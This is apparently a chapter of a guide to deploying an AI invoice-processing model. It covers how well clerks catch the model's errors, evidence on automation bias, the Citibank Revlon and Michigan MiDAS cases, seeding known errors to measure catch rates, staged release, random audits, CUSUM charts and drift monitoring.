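The firm's plan assumes that its clerks catch 70% of the model's errors, but so far it has tested only the model. The clerks' catch rate depends partly on how the firm organises their work: which invoices they see, how many of those contain an error, how long they have for each one and what is on the screen.

### Before every payment, on doubtful cases, or afterwards

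Clerks can approve every payment, review only the invoices that the model is unsure of, or audit a sample after payment. The earlier month had 100 errors in 10,000 invoices, including 14 among the 7,000 above the threshold. Suppose clerks catch 70% of the errors in the invoices they check, whichever type of review they do.

| Role | Invoices checked | Errors stopped before payment | Wrong payments that go out |
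|---|---|---|---|
| Approving every payment | 10,000 | 70 | 30 |
| Reviewing doubtful invoices | 3,000 | 60 | 40 |
| Auditing a random 3% afterwards | 300 | 0 | 100, of which the audit finds about 2 |

Having a person approve every payment stops ten more errors than having one review only the doubtful invoices, but for small invoices the 7,000 extra checks cost more than they save, as calculated earlier. Approving every payment also gives people a chance to catch errors that the model made with high confidence, such as the printing date that Gemini returned as an issue date. They can't catch an error if the information they see doesn't reveal it, as with a convincing forgery shown without the purchase order.

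Even perfect reviewers would miss the 14 errors above the threshold if they saw only doubtful invoices. An audit comes too late to stop a payment, but it covers invoices nobody reviewed and can reveal errors that will happen again. If the sample shows that the firm paid "INV-1041" and "1041" as two invoices, a programmer can correct the rule and search for other duplicates.

Weak human review can leave as many errors uncorrected as a weak model. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated reviews of payments in SNAP, the US food-assistance programme. In the standard case, the AI flagged 80% of detectable errors and reviewers corrected 80% of those, removing 64% in total. Lowering either figure to 60% reduces the total to 48%. In both cases, 17 jurisdictions reached the study's target if people reviewed only flagged cases. When people also did some ordinary review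 of unflagged cases, 24 jurisdictions reached it with the weaker reviewers and 25 with the weaker AI.

### Deference to the model's answer

People who see a machine's answer before forming their own tend to accept it even when it is wrong, which is called automation bias. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) measured this among clinicians on cases where an AI system's advice was wrong. Clinicians working alone decided 62% of these cases correctly, compared with 50% when they saw the advice.

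The study also tested withholding the advice when the AI was uncertain. Accuracy on the same cases was then 55%, and the false positive rate was 41%, compared with 55% with full advice and 40% for clinicians working alone. However, withholding advice increased false negatives. A clerk might likewise take the absence of a warning as a sign that an invoice is fine.

Experienced reviewers are misled less often by wrong AI suggestions, but they still miss many errors. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists each read 40 mammograms with AI suggestions, 12 of which were deliberately wrong. Wrong suggestions reduced the share of correct ratings from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

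Other studies have found much less deference. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine gave online workers tasks in which they had no stake, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that found no bias had experts doing tasks from their own field, and the other studies of that kind found much weaker evidence of bias. A firm's clerks know invoices and have a reason to get them right, so they may do better than online workers. But the radiologists were also experts doing a familiar task, so the firm can't assume its clerks are immune to automation bias.

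People can also be better at resisting wrong advice without being better at using correct advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared members of the public with cadets at West Point, the US military academy. Participants made an identification themselves, then saw a recommendation that might contradict it. The public switched to a wrong recommendation 9.0% of the time and the cadets 3.9%, but the cadets were no more likely to accept a correct one. Telling clerks to distrust the model could therefore lead them to reject correct readings as well as wrong ones.

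The design of the review screen also affects how many errors people correct. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's annotations. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort. A firm encourages approval if a clerk can approve an invoice with one click but has to fill in a form to reject it.

The firm can reduce clerks' deference to the model by having them type the amount and payee from the image before they see the model's reading. The code then compares the two readings. This takes longer than clicking "approve", so the firm might do it only for large invoices or critical fields with low scores. It doesn't help if the clerk and the model misread a smudged digit the same way.

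### Professionals who ignored good advice and absorbed bad advice

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination, as EU law expects it to. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first had 528 people in Italy and Germany act as job and loan applicants. The applicants added up numbers for five minutes and played a game in which they were lent money, which then tripled in value, and chose how much to repay.

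The researchers then trained models to predict who would do well. A "fair" version used age, education, income and an interview score. A "generic" version also used gender and nationality. It favoured men strongly and Germans less strongly.

In the main experiment, 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals each chose between two applicants 12 times, and their pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants performed. About a third worked without AI, a third with the fair version and a third with the generic one. The screen showed the AI's grade for each characteristic. The researchers also told the group using the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

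Most participants would have earned significantly more by always following either AI, but they earned no more than participants without AI. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. They were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one.

The generic AI still changed whom participants chose. Without AI, participants favoured women over men, but the generic AI led to discrimination against women and against Italian applicants. The fair AI improved decisions by removing the gender preference, but it did not reduce bias by nationality.

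Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the main problem was algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. But a small influence on each choice was enough to pass on the AI's bias. A reviewer who examines one pair of applicants at a time may find nothing wrong, because the discrimination appears only in the totals. A bank has to compare approvals and refusals across groups afterwards to find this kind of bias.

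An invoice clerk has an easier task than these professionals, because an account number is either right or wrong and the clerk can look it up. The experiment also had small stakes, about €4 to €6 per person. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, the professionals asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI and feedback on whether their decisions had been right. Invoice clerks often lack this feedback too, because another department may discover a wrong payment weeks later.

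### Errors too rare to look for

Even a clerk who doesn't trust the model may stop looking for errors after approving a hundred correct invoices in a row. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) examined this problem by reanalysing an experiment in which 57 students classified pictures of white blood cells as cancerous or not. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, students missed 51.1% of them on average. In blocks where cancerous cells were more common, they missed fewer but wrongly flagged more healthy cells.

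The students knew the share of cancerous cells before each block, but got no feedback during the main part of the experiment. Errors at the firm are rarer still, at about 2.9% of the doubtful invoices (86 of 3,000) and 1% of all invoices. Finding a wrong account number differs from recognising a cell, so the clerks' catch rate could be higher or lower than the students'. But the result is a reason to doubt the assumption that clerks would catch 70% of errors in every role. Clerks who approve every payment see errors about a third as often as those who review only the doubtful ones, and may catch a smaller share of them.

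Majority voting doesn't solve the problem when errors are this rare. If each reviewer independently catches 48.9% of errors, a majority of three catches 48.4% and a majority of seven catches 47.6%. In the experiment, the majority of seven students also missed more cancerous cells than the average student when only 10% of cells were cancerous. Voting reduced misses when 25% or more were cancerous.

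The firm can catch more errors by holding a payment if any reviewer objects. Two independent reviewers who each miss 51.1% of errors would both miss only 26%. The rule also delays more correct invoices, because a false alarm from either reviewer holds the payment.

Epping and colleagues then ran a field experiment on a platform where people label medical images. For some images with known answers, the platform told people whether they were right. When the researchers raised the share of cancerous cells in these images from 20% to 50%, people missed fewer cancerous cells in the other images, where the share stayed at 20%. Asking for a probability instead of a yes or no also reduced misses. A clerk who thinks there is a 30% chance that an invoice is wrong may approve it if the only choices are "right" and "wrong", even though the firm would want to hold it.

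### Three approvals for one wrong payment

Citibank handled payments on a $1.8 billion loan to the cosmetics company Revlon. On 11 August 2020 it meant to pass on $7.8 million in interest to the lenders, but it mistakenly used about $894 million of its own money to repay the loan. No AI was involved. Three people had approved the transaction: one entered it, a second checked it and a senior manager gave final approval.

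The trial court found that all three made the same mistake. To pay the interest in Citibank's software, staff had to enter the transaction as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan, and then divert the principal to an internal account. The bank's manual required them to set three fields to do this, but they set only one, which all three believed was enough. The software warned that money would leave the bank, but did not give the amount.

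If three independent reviewers each caught 70% of errors, only 2.7% of errors (0.3³) would get past all three. At Citibank, the second and third reviewers shared the first one's misunderstanding, so they added almost no protection against it. Reviewers can also add little protection when they defer to an earlier opinion, even one from a person. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which wrong advice made people less accurate whether it was labeled as coming from an AI or a human.

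Some lenders returned the money. The principal and interest on the loans of those who refused came to $558.6 million, according to the appeals court in *Citibank v. Brigade* (2022). The trial court had let them keep the money, but the appeals court ruled for Citibank in September 2022, when about $500 million was still in dispute, according to East & Partners' *Citi Wins Errant Revlon Wire Transfer Appeal* (2022). Law360's *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers* records that the bank settled with all ten remaining lenders that December, 28 months after the payment.

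Each approver could have found the error easily if the screen had shown the total about to leave the bank next to the $7.8 million expected. For the same reason, Lonkar wants reviewers to see the source image, the exact text the model read and its location on the page, any conversion the system applied, and the results of its checks. If the firm's clerks see only "Amount: 50,000.00", they can't tell that the amount on the invoice is 500.00. A second approver should also work out the expected payment from the order before looking at the first approver's figure.

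### Michigan's unemployment-fraud system

Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to look for fraud by people who had received benefits. The system was rule-based and did not learn from data. A federal district judge in the Eastern District of Michigan called it "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence" in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*.

When MiDAS found a discrepancy between a claim and an employer's records, it sent the claimant a questionnaire. Anyone who failed to answer within 10 days online or 14 days by post was automatically guilty of fraud under the rules. People who chose certain answers were also automatically guilty, even if they wrote that they had not meant to give false information. The system then billed them for repayment and a penalty, and could take the money from their tax refunds and wages. One claimant who did not answer received a bill for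 $34,475, of which $28,380 was the penalty.

Michigan later reviewed 62,784 unappealed fraud findings made between October 2013 and August 2015. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results.

| How the agency had decided | Cases | Share reversed on review |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
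| Computer, then referral to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

These final figures replace the often-quoted 93% that Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported from a first, partial review. In most reversed cases, people had received too much but had not intended fraud, so a reversal did not necessarily mean that the claimant had been entitled to the money.

The lower rate in the second row suggests that investigators helped, but the agency did not assign cases to them at random, so the difference may partly reflect the cases themselves. Reviewers still reversed 44% of the findings that investigators had seen. One reason is that staff could decide cases using the same rules as the computer, so a person who correctly applied a rule that silence means fraud would confirm the computer's error.

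Staff worked from the same misleading data as the automated system. An interim review found that 72% of reversals in cases with staff involvement came from averaging wages over a whole quarter, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). Suppose someone earns $1,300 in the first week of a 13-week quarter, loses the job and claims benefits. The average is $100 a week, so the person appears to have worked while claiming. A reviewer who sees only the average can't find the mistake, but weekly pay records would reveal it.

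A consulting company had advised the agency to have an examiner review the system's recommendations. Under its proposal, though, the examiner would have needed a manager's approval only to disagree with a recommendation. The same kind of extra effort discouraged corrections in the annotation experiment.

The review led to more than $20.8 million in refunds, but it came two to four years after the original decisions. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) reports that a court did not approve a separate $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people until January 2024. An audit of a few hundred cases in the first month could have revealed an error rate this high.

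### Measuring the catch rate with seeded errors

The firm can't calculate its catch rate from the errors that clerks report, because it doesn't know how many they missed. It can measure the rate by seeding, which means adding known errors to the review queue.

1. Take invoices whose correct data the firm has already established, and change the model's output while leaving the page as it was. The changes should copy errors that the model really makes.
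2. Mix these cases into the normal queue with nothing to identify them. Ordinary code must block them from payment, so that a missed seed doesn't cost anything.
3. Count how many the clerks stop, and show them the ones they missed.

The firm should tell clerks that it seeds errors, but not when. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a study of an AI model that reviews financial briefs, lists useful errors to seed: a figure from an old period, a year-to-date figure in place of a quarterly one, another company's figure, swapped digits and a ratio with the wrong numerator. On invoices, the equivalents include last month's total and another supplier's account number.

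If clerks catch 70 of 100 seeded errors, the 95% confidence interval for their catch rate is about 60% to 78%. With 86 real errors in the queue, they would miss about 26, but the number could plausibly be anywhere from 19 to 34. If they catch 280 of 400 seeded errors, the interval narrows to about 65% to 74%. The firm can spread the 400 errors over several months, as long as the clerks' working conditions stay the same.

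The overall rate can hide a type of error that clerks hardly ever notice. Suppose the 100 seeds were of four types.

| Seeded error | Seeded | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong amount | 25 | 24 |
| Wrong payee | 25 | 20 |
| Wrong account number | 25 | 16 |
| Second copy of a paid invoice | 25 | 10 |

If 60% of the real errors are duplicates, 20% are wrong account numbers and the other two types are 10% each, the catch rate on real errors is about 54%, not 70%. The catch rate for duplicates is uncertain, since 10 out of 25 gives an interval of 23% to 59%, but it is low enough to suggest that the screen should show clerks each supplier's recent payments.

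Seeding can make clerks seem to catch a larger share of errors than they normally do. They may recognise a seed because its date is old. Adding 100 errors to a queue that had 86 also makes errors more than twice as common, which may keep clerks more alert than usual. A firm that seeds for one month and then stops can't assume the catch rate will last. It could add a few seeds every week instead, and use separate practice batches with many errors to give clerks the kind of feedback that helped in the field experiment. Seeds in the review queue don't measure errors that never reach it.

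### What else to record

A reviewer who rejects every invoice would catch every seeded error, so the firm also has to count the correct outputs that clerks wrongly change. A second person can check a sample of the changes against the source documents, without knowing which value came from the model. If clerks made 200 changes in a month and 20 of them replaced a correct value, they introduced 20 new errors while correcting up to 180.

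Some cases remain unresolved because the scan is illegible or the supplier hasn't replied. The firm should report these separately, along with how long each has been waiting. Counting them as caught would reward clerks for passing on every difficult invoice, and leaving them out would hide late payments. Lonkar recommends recording the reviewer's action, the time it took, a reason code and any later correction for each case.

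The time spent on each case helps show whether a review took place. If a clerk approves 40 invoices at four seconds each, nobody has compared the account numbers. An average of three minutes can hide these quick approvals if a few difficult invoices took half an hour. The firm can also record whether the clerk opened the image and the purchase order. *Counting the Bandages* uses a similar measure for its AI reviewer, which has to look up each line of a company's accounts separately, so the software can count how much the reviewer checked.

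Such records also show whether a person made a decision at all. In the Michigan case, an agency witness said an examiner had decided one claimant's case. But the log showed changes made seconds apart between 8 pm and 1 am, next to the word "batch", which marked automatic steps.

### How many clerks the firm needs

If 40% of the firm's 10,000 monthly invoices go to review and each takes three minutes, the clerks need 200 hours a month. If each clerk works 150 hours a month, that requires one full-time clerk and a third of another's time. The monthly figure understates the need if invoices arrive unevenly. If half of the 4,000 arrive in the last five working days of the month, reviewing them that week takes 100 hours, or about three clerks' work.

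Suppose the volume doubles because the firm buys another company. The clerks now have 8,000 invoices to review, which would take 400 hours. If the firm still has only 200 hours of clerk time, it can let 4,000 invoices a month pile up, or the clerks can spend 90 seconds on each. At the old pace, a clerk might have spent 90 seconds comparing the invoice with its image and another 90 checking the order and the delivery. With half the time, clerks are likely to skip the second check, which is their best chance of noticing a forged invoice.

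If clerks catch a smaller share of errors as volume rises, the number they miss can grow much faster than the volume. Suppose the queue used to contain 90 errors and clerks caught 70% of them, missing 27. With twice as many invoices, the queue contains 180 errors, and if the catch rate falls to 40%, clerks miss 108, four times as many as before. The firm would need to run a seeded test at the new pace to find out how far its own catch rate falls.

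The same thing can happen without growth in volume. If a large supplier changes its invoice layout and 1,000 invoices that used to pass automatically go to review, they add 50 hours of work. The firm should decide in advance what happens to invoices that clerks can't reach in time. Those that aren't yet due can wait, and clerks who normally do other work can help with the rest if they already know how to check an invoice.

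## Releasing in stages and monitoring afterwards

The firm has tested its model on past invoices and measured how many errors its clerks catch, but it has not yet made any payments based on the model's output alone. It can release the system in stages, each risking more money than the last, and start the next stage only when the results meet a limit it set in advance.

### Four stages and the limits between them

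Suppose the firm wants an error rate of at most 0.2% among automatic payments, and 4,000 of the 7,000 small invoices it plans to automate each month are for $200 or less.

| Stage | What happens | Size | Move on if | Stop at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | The model decides past invoices with known answers | 4,000 invoices it would pay | At most 3 are wrong | The 4th error |
| Shadow running | The model decides live invoices, but clerks make the payments | One full month, about 7,000 invoices it would pay | At most 7 are wrong | The 8th error |
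| Low-value payments | The model pays known suppliers up to $200 each, and two people check every payment afterwards | 4,000 payments | At most 3 are wrong | The 4th error |
| Wider release | The cap rises to $1,000, and people audit a random sample | 7,000 payments a month, 300 audited | No end date | An alarm from the chart described below |

The firm starts a stage only after the previous one has succeeded with the same version of the model, rules and thresholds. If it changes any of these, it restarts the count with new invoices. It should also stop at the first error that is certain to recur, such as paying an invoice twice because a rule treats "INV-1041" and "1041" as different invoices.

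A model with a true error rate of 0.2% would pass each of the first three stages less than 5% of the time. The limits also stop some better models. A model with a 0.1% error rate would pass the shadow stage about 60% of the time and the low-value stage 43% of the time. At 0.05%, the figures are 97% and 86%. The firm therefore needs either a model with an error rate well below the limit or larger samples.

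Shadow running reveals problems that a replay of old files can miss, such as a supplier list that updates a day late or a system that times out at the end of the month. The clerks' payments are an independent check only if the clerks can't see the model's output during this stage. The firm examines every invoice on which the model and the clerk differ and a random sample of the rest, as in the comparison with old records. If two people check 1,500 matching payments, at a cost of $12,000, and find no errors, the firm can be 95% confident that the model and the clerk are both wrong on fewer than 0.2% of matching payments.

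Checking all 4,000 low-value payments at $8 each costs $32,000, so this stage saves nothing. Once fully released, the system saves $28,000 a month on reviews. The firm can raise the cap gradually through a canary release, in which the model at first pays a random fifth of the invoices between $200 and $1,000.

Lonkar adds a stage after shadow running in which people use the model's output but verify the critical fields before acting on it. During this stage, the firm can plant errors to measure how many its clerks catch. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which US bank regulators issued jointly in April 2026, suggests that a bank limit a model's use or monitor it more closely if the bank needs the model before testing is finished. The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, but the same precautions make sense for them.

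### What shadow running cannot show

In shadow running the model's decisions have no effect, so nobody reacts to them. Once it starts paying invoices, suppliers may notice that the firm pays those under $1,000 within minutes and never questions them. A dishonest supplier could then deliver part of an order and bill for all of it. If it did this on 30 invoices a month and overcharged $100 on each, the firm would lose $3,000, more than the $2,800 it expects to lose from the model's own 14 errors.

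Fraudsters also react, by copying the forgeries that get paid, but a month of shadow running contains only the fraud attempted against the clerks. Like a replay, shadow running is also reliable for a savings service only if customers would behave the same when the money really moved.

*On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) cites the general argument that an effective model ought to change the world it acts on, so a shift in the data after release may mean that the system is working. The firm can't avoid reactions to its system, but starting with payments of up to $200 limits how much the early ones cost.

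Shadow running also does not test the connection to the bank, because the system sends no instructions. The firm will see duplicate instructions, rejected payments and lost replies only when it makes real payments.

### Errors that surface late or never

After release, a firm that relies on complaints to find errors would mostly find underpayments and late payments, because suppliers complain about these much more than about overpayments. A supplier who receives $50 for a $500 invoice will call within days, while one who receives $500 twice may say nothing, or may record a credit that the firm never claims. Hello Digit heard from its customers daily because overdrafts show up on bank statements.

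Reports of errors also take time to arrive. Suppose the firm makes 14 wrong payments every month and learns of 3 within a month, 7 within two months and 10 within three. At the end of June, it knows of 10 errors among its March payments, 7 among those from April and 3 among those from May. The error rate seems to be falling quickly, although it hasn't changed. The firm should allow the same time for reports when it compares months, for example by counting the errors it knew of 60 days after each month ended.

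When a system refuses a request, its operator may never learn what would have happened if it had been approved. Suppose a lender's model approves 6,000 loan applications and refuses 4,000. The lender will find out how many of the 6,000 borrowers repay, but not how many of the other 4,000 would have. If the model wrongly treats seasonal workers as bad risks, few of them get loans, so the repayment records used to train the next version contain little evidence to correct the mistake.

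The lender can learn about refused applicants by approving a small random sample of them. Suppose the model predicts that 20% of the 4,000 refused applicants would default. The lender picks 200 of them at random and lends each $1,000. If 16 default, the estimated default rate is 8%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5% to 13%. The model greatly overestimated the risk, and the lender lost at most $16,000 to learn this. Because every refused applicant had a 1 in 20 chance of selection, the lender counts each sampled loan as 20 applications when it retrains the model.

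A default also harms the borrower, so the lender should leave out applicants who clearly can't afford the repayments. The result then applies only to the people who could have been selected. If staff choose the 200, they will probably pick the applicants who look best, and the sample will make the refused group seem safer than it is.

A bank can do the same with its fraud screen by releasing a random sample of the small payments it would have stopped. If it releases 100 payments of up to $50 each and eight are fraudulent, it loses at most $400 and learns how often its alerts are wrong. The invoice firm needs this method less, because its clerks look at every invoice that the model declines to pay.

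### Auditing automatic payments at random

To find errors that nobody reports, the firm has to check payments that seem to have gone well. Each month it picks 300 of the 7,000 automatic payments at random, and two people compare each one with the invoice, the order and the delivery record. This costs $2,400 a month. The firm can use this simple random sample to estimate the share of payments that are wrong. If its limit were on the money lost, a dollar-weighted sample, in which larger payments are more likely to be picked, would be more suitable.

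If p is the true error rate, the chance of at least one error among 300 independent payments is 1 − (1 − p)³⁰⁰.

| True error rate | Chance of at least one error in the sample | Chance of at least two |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 26% | 4% |
| 0.2% | 45% | 12% |
| 0.5% | 78% | 44% |
| 1% | 95% | 80% |

A sample of 300 will therefore almost always contain an error if the rate has risen to 1%. But one error is weak evidence of a rise, because it also turns up in almost half of months when the rate is the acceptable 0.2%. If the firm waits for two errors in the same month, it will still get a false alarm about every eight months. It will also ignore one error every month, which would suggest a rate of about 0.3%.

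The firm should spread the audit over the month, at about 14 payments per working day. If it audits everything at the end of the month, a fault that began on the 2nd will run for four weeks before anyone looks.

### A chart that permits repeated looks

Checking results every day or month makes a false alarm more likely. If the firm runs a separate test each month, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one over a year is 46%. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated this problem using an ordinary 90% confidence bound that they recalculated as data arrived. At any single sample size the bound was wrong about 10% of the time, as intended, but the chance that it had been wrong at some point soon rose well above that. Dividing the permitted 10% among all the checks kept false alarms down,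 but it made the bounds so wide that real changes took longer to detect.

A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, is designed for repeated looks. It keeps a running score that rises with each error and falls slightly with each correct payment. Gomon, Fiocco and colleagues (2023), in *SUrvival Control Chart EStimation Software in R*, describe its use for monitoring deaths after surgery, where hospitals also need to notice a small rise in a rare event. The user chooses an acceptable error rate p₀ and a rate p₁ that should set off an alarm. After the nth audited payment, the score is

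Sₙ = max(0, Sₙ₋₁ + Wₙ),

where Wₙ is ln(p₁/p₀) if the payment was wrong and ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)) if it was correct. With p₀ = 0.2% and p₁ = 1%, an error adds 1.609 and a correct payment subtracts 0.00805, so 200 correct payments cancel one error. The score can't fall below zero. Without that rule, a long run of good results would build up a large negative score, and the chart would react late when things went wrong.

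The firm also has to choose the score at which it raises an alarm. Gomon and colleagues recommend basing this score on a tolerable rate of false alarms, such as one every five years. For this firm, that rate gives a score of about 4. If the error rate then rises from 0.2% to 1%, the alarm comes after an average of about 440 audited payments, or a month and a half. A rise to only 0.5% takes more than five months to detect.

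Suppose the error rate is 0.2% for the first 600 audited payments, then rises to 1% because several suppliers adopt a new invoice layout. The audit finds errors at payments 140, 660, 790, 880 and 960.

| Audited payment | Result | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | Error | 1.61 |
| 340 | 200 correct payments since the error | 0 |
| 660 | Error | 1.61 |
| 790 | Error | 2.18 |
| 880 | Error | 3.07 |
| 960 | Error | 4.05, above the limit |

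The alarm comes 360 audited payments after the change, early in the fourth month. A rule that raises the alarm after two errors in one month would have done so sooner, at payment 790, but it gives far more false alarms.

Butt (2026), in *Bernoulli CUSUM and Bayes-Optimal Detection Ceilings for Trust Fraud*, notes that when results are simply right or wrong and the two rates are known, no other method with the same frequency of false alarms has a shorter worst-case delay than this chart. But the chart can't make up for a lack of data. Butt applied it to traders on Bitcoin-OTC, a marketplace whose members rate each other, where a typical trader has only two ratings. No detector that used each trader's ratings separately could achieve an F1 score above 0.451 against one type of dishonest trader. The firm would have the same difficulty with a separate chart for each supplier, since most suppliers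 would have one or two audited payments a year. A single chart for all suppliers with new layouts is more practical.

Podkopaev and Ramdas instead use a confidence sequence, a series of bounds that stay valid however often someone checks them. Their method calculates an upper bound on the error rate in the test before release and a lower bound on the error rate since release. It raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than a chosen tolerance. If the error rate never rises by more than the tolerance, the chance of a false alarm is at most a level the user chooses, such as 5%, even if monitoring never stops. A CUSUM chart will eventually raise a false alarm. The method also works when the right answers arrive late and in batches, as they do with disputed payments.

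The drawback is that the method tracks the average error rate since monitoring began. After two years the firm will have audited 7,200 payments. If the error rate has been 0.2% and then jumps to 1%, another month of audits raises the average only to about 0.23%. To detect such a jump quickly, the firm has to keep starting new tests alongside the old one, but then it no longer has a guaranteed chance of never getting a false alarm.

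### Changes in the invoices, the right answers and the model

An alarm shows that errors have become more common, but not why. Three kinds of change can cause the increase, and each needs a different response.

| What changes | Example | Early signal | How to confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The inputs | A large supplier adopts a new layout | More unfamiliar layouts, lower scores, a longer review queue | Check a sample of the new invoices |
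| The relation between inputs and right answers | A supplier used to print the total after its discount and now prints it before | Usually none in the inputs, but clerks correct more amounts | Compare recent decisions with newly checked answers |
| The model | The vendor updates a model that the firm uses over the internet | Different outputs for the same stored invoices | Test the new version against the old one |

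Computers can monitor inputs with little human work because nobody has to determine the correct decision for each case. Banks often use the population stability index (PSI), which measures how much the mix of cases has changed. To calculate it, they sort cases into groups, multiply the change in each group's share by the logarithm of the new share divided by the old, and add up the results. If handwritten invoices grow from 10% to 20% of the total and all others fall from 90% to 80%, the PSI is 0.1 × ln(0.2/0.1) − 0.1 × ln(0.8/0.9), or 0.08.

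A change in the inputs may not matter, though. Podkopaev and Ramdas altered images of handwritten digits in several ways and tracked how often a neural network misread them. Only shifting the digits raised the error rate above their tolerance consistently, although to a person it looks like the least harmful change. Blurring the images or drawing zigzag lines over them did less damage. Lonkar therefore treats an alert about inputs as a reason to sample and check cases, never as evidence by itself that accuracy has fallen.

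Monitoring the inputs won't detect a change in the relation between inputs and right answers. For example, a supplier's invoice may look the same as last month's, and the model's confidence score may be just as high, but the firm now pays 2% too much. Only audits, corrections and complaints reveal the error.

*AI Assurance* (2026) warns that vendors don't always announce updates to the models they host, so a model can change without the firm's knowledge. Its hypothetical example is a travel assistant that gradually stops following an instruction while no software reports an error. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes a possible real case, in which Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a database function that passed every test one day, but the version it wrote the next day failed a test for the safe handling of text. The testing was small and manual, so the difference could also have come from the ordinary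 randomness of a language model.

The same study found that switching between versions affected tasks involving structured data more than others. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, wrapped its answers in an extra layer of data. An accounts system that reads the amount from a fixed position could then find nothing there, or the wrong number.

The firm can detect such changes by running a fixed set of, say, 500 old invoices through the system every night. The invoices and their correct answers stay the same, so different outputs suggest a change in the model or the software around it. The firm first has to run the set several times with one version to learn how much the outputs normally vary. If results on the fixed set don't change but audits find more errors, the cause is probably in the new invoices or their correct answers.

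Before accepting an announced update, the firm can run the old and new versions on the same invoices. *RADE* (2026) proposes measuring the share of cases in which the outcome changes, for example from payment to review. If 30 of 2,000 invoices get a different outcome, the share is 1.5%, and people can inspect those 30. The firm has to compare the data as well as the outcome, because both versions might pay an invoice while one pays $500 and the other $50,000. Comparing only error rates isn't enough either, because each version might make ten errors but on different invoices, and the clerks may know how to catch only the old version's errors.

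Lonkar wants a new test after any change to the model, the text-recognition program, the prompt, the image processing, the data format, the validation rules or the threshold, because each can alter the payment. A new invoice layout, or a large change in language or scan quality, also calls for a new test. The firm should therefore ask its vendor to keep the current version available until the new one has passed. An updated model goes through the stages again, starting with the replay, while a new layout from one supplier may need testing only on a sample of that supplier's invoices.

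### How much models have deteriorated in published tests

Recent studies have measured how models deteriorate by training them on older records and running them on later ones. This is more like replaying past data than monitoring a live system, but it shows how differently models can deteriorate.

Ozechi (2026), in *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, trained fraud detectors on the first 60% of a public collection of transactions and tested them on four later periods of 59,054 transactions each. One detector looked for unusual transactions without using fraud labels. Between the first and last test periods, its F1 score fell from 0.27 to 0.20 and its area under the precision-recall curve fell by 46%. Fraud was somewhat rarer in the later periods, which lowers both measures, but both kept falling in the last period, when fraud became more common again.

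A second model, trained on labelled fraud cases, showed no significant decline over the same periods. Ozechi also found no sign that the relation between the inputs and fraud had changed. The same change in inputs therefore reduced the performance of only one model. Retraining the first, weaker model on newer data raised its F1 score by about 6% to 10%, but the retrained versions also declined over time.

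Credit models can keep ranking borrowers correctly while their probabilities become wrong. *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026) found no loss of ranking ability when its models were applied to a later period (AUROC stayed between 0.61 and 0.66). But the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and what happened, worsened by 0.047 to 0.049. According to the study, this pattern is consistent with a higher default rate. A lender that monitored only AUROC would have missed the problem, and the firm could too. If every invoice becomes twice as likely to be wrong, the scores still rank invoices in the same order, but the same threshold lets through twice as many errors.

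*CredWise* (2026) measured how a credit model's inputs changed. By 2018, the share of available credit that borrowers were using had a population stability index (PSI) of 0.33, above the 0.25 that analysts commonly treat as a large change. But the ranking of the model's most influential factors hardly changed, and the study says that a high PSI alone doesn't prove that a model has got worse.

Changes accumulate over a longer period. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) followed a model trained on 2008 loans from Lending Club, a US online lender, to 2018. The total drift score, which measures change rather than errors, reached 26.7, above the alarm level of 20. The study calls this a stress test because a real lender would have updated its model in those ten years.

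The two fraud results also show that the choice of measure can produce an alarm. On the dataset Ozechi used, the Lending Club study found a PSI below 0.07 in every period, which suggests little change, while Ozechi's statistical test found significant changes in 54% to 70% of the inputs. These results are compatible because, with tens of thousands of transactions, a test will detect differences too small to matter. *ChequeMark* (2026), which describes a cheque-fraud model, proposes a retraining alert whenever such a test gives a p-value below 0.01 for an important input. At a large bank, that alert might go off constantly. The paper also proposes an alert when the model's 30-day average performance drops by more than 5%, which is more useful but requires confirmed fraud cases.

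For document systems, Jin and colleagues do not measure how their method's error rate changes over time, so the invoice firm has little evidence beyond its own audits.

### Responding to an alarm

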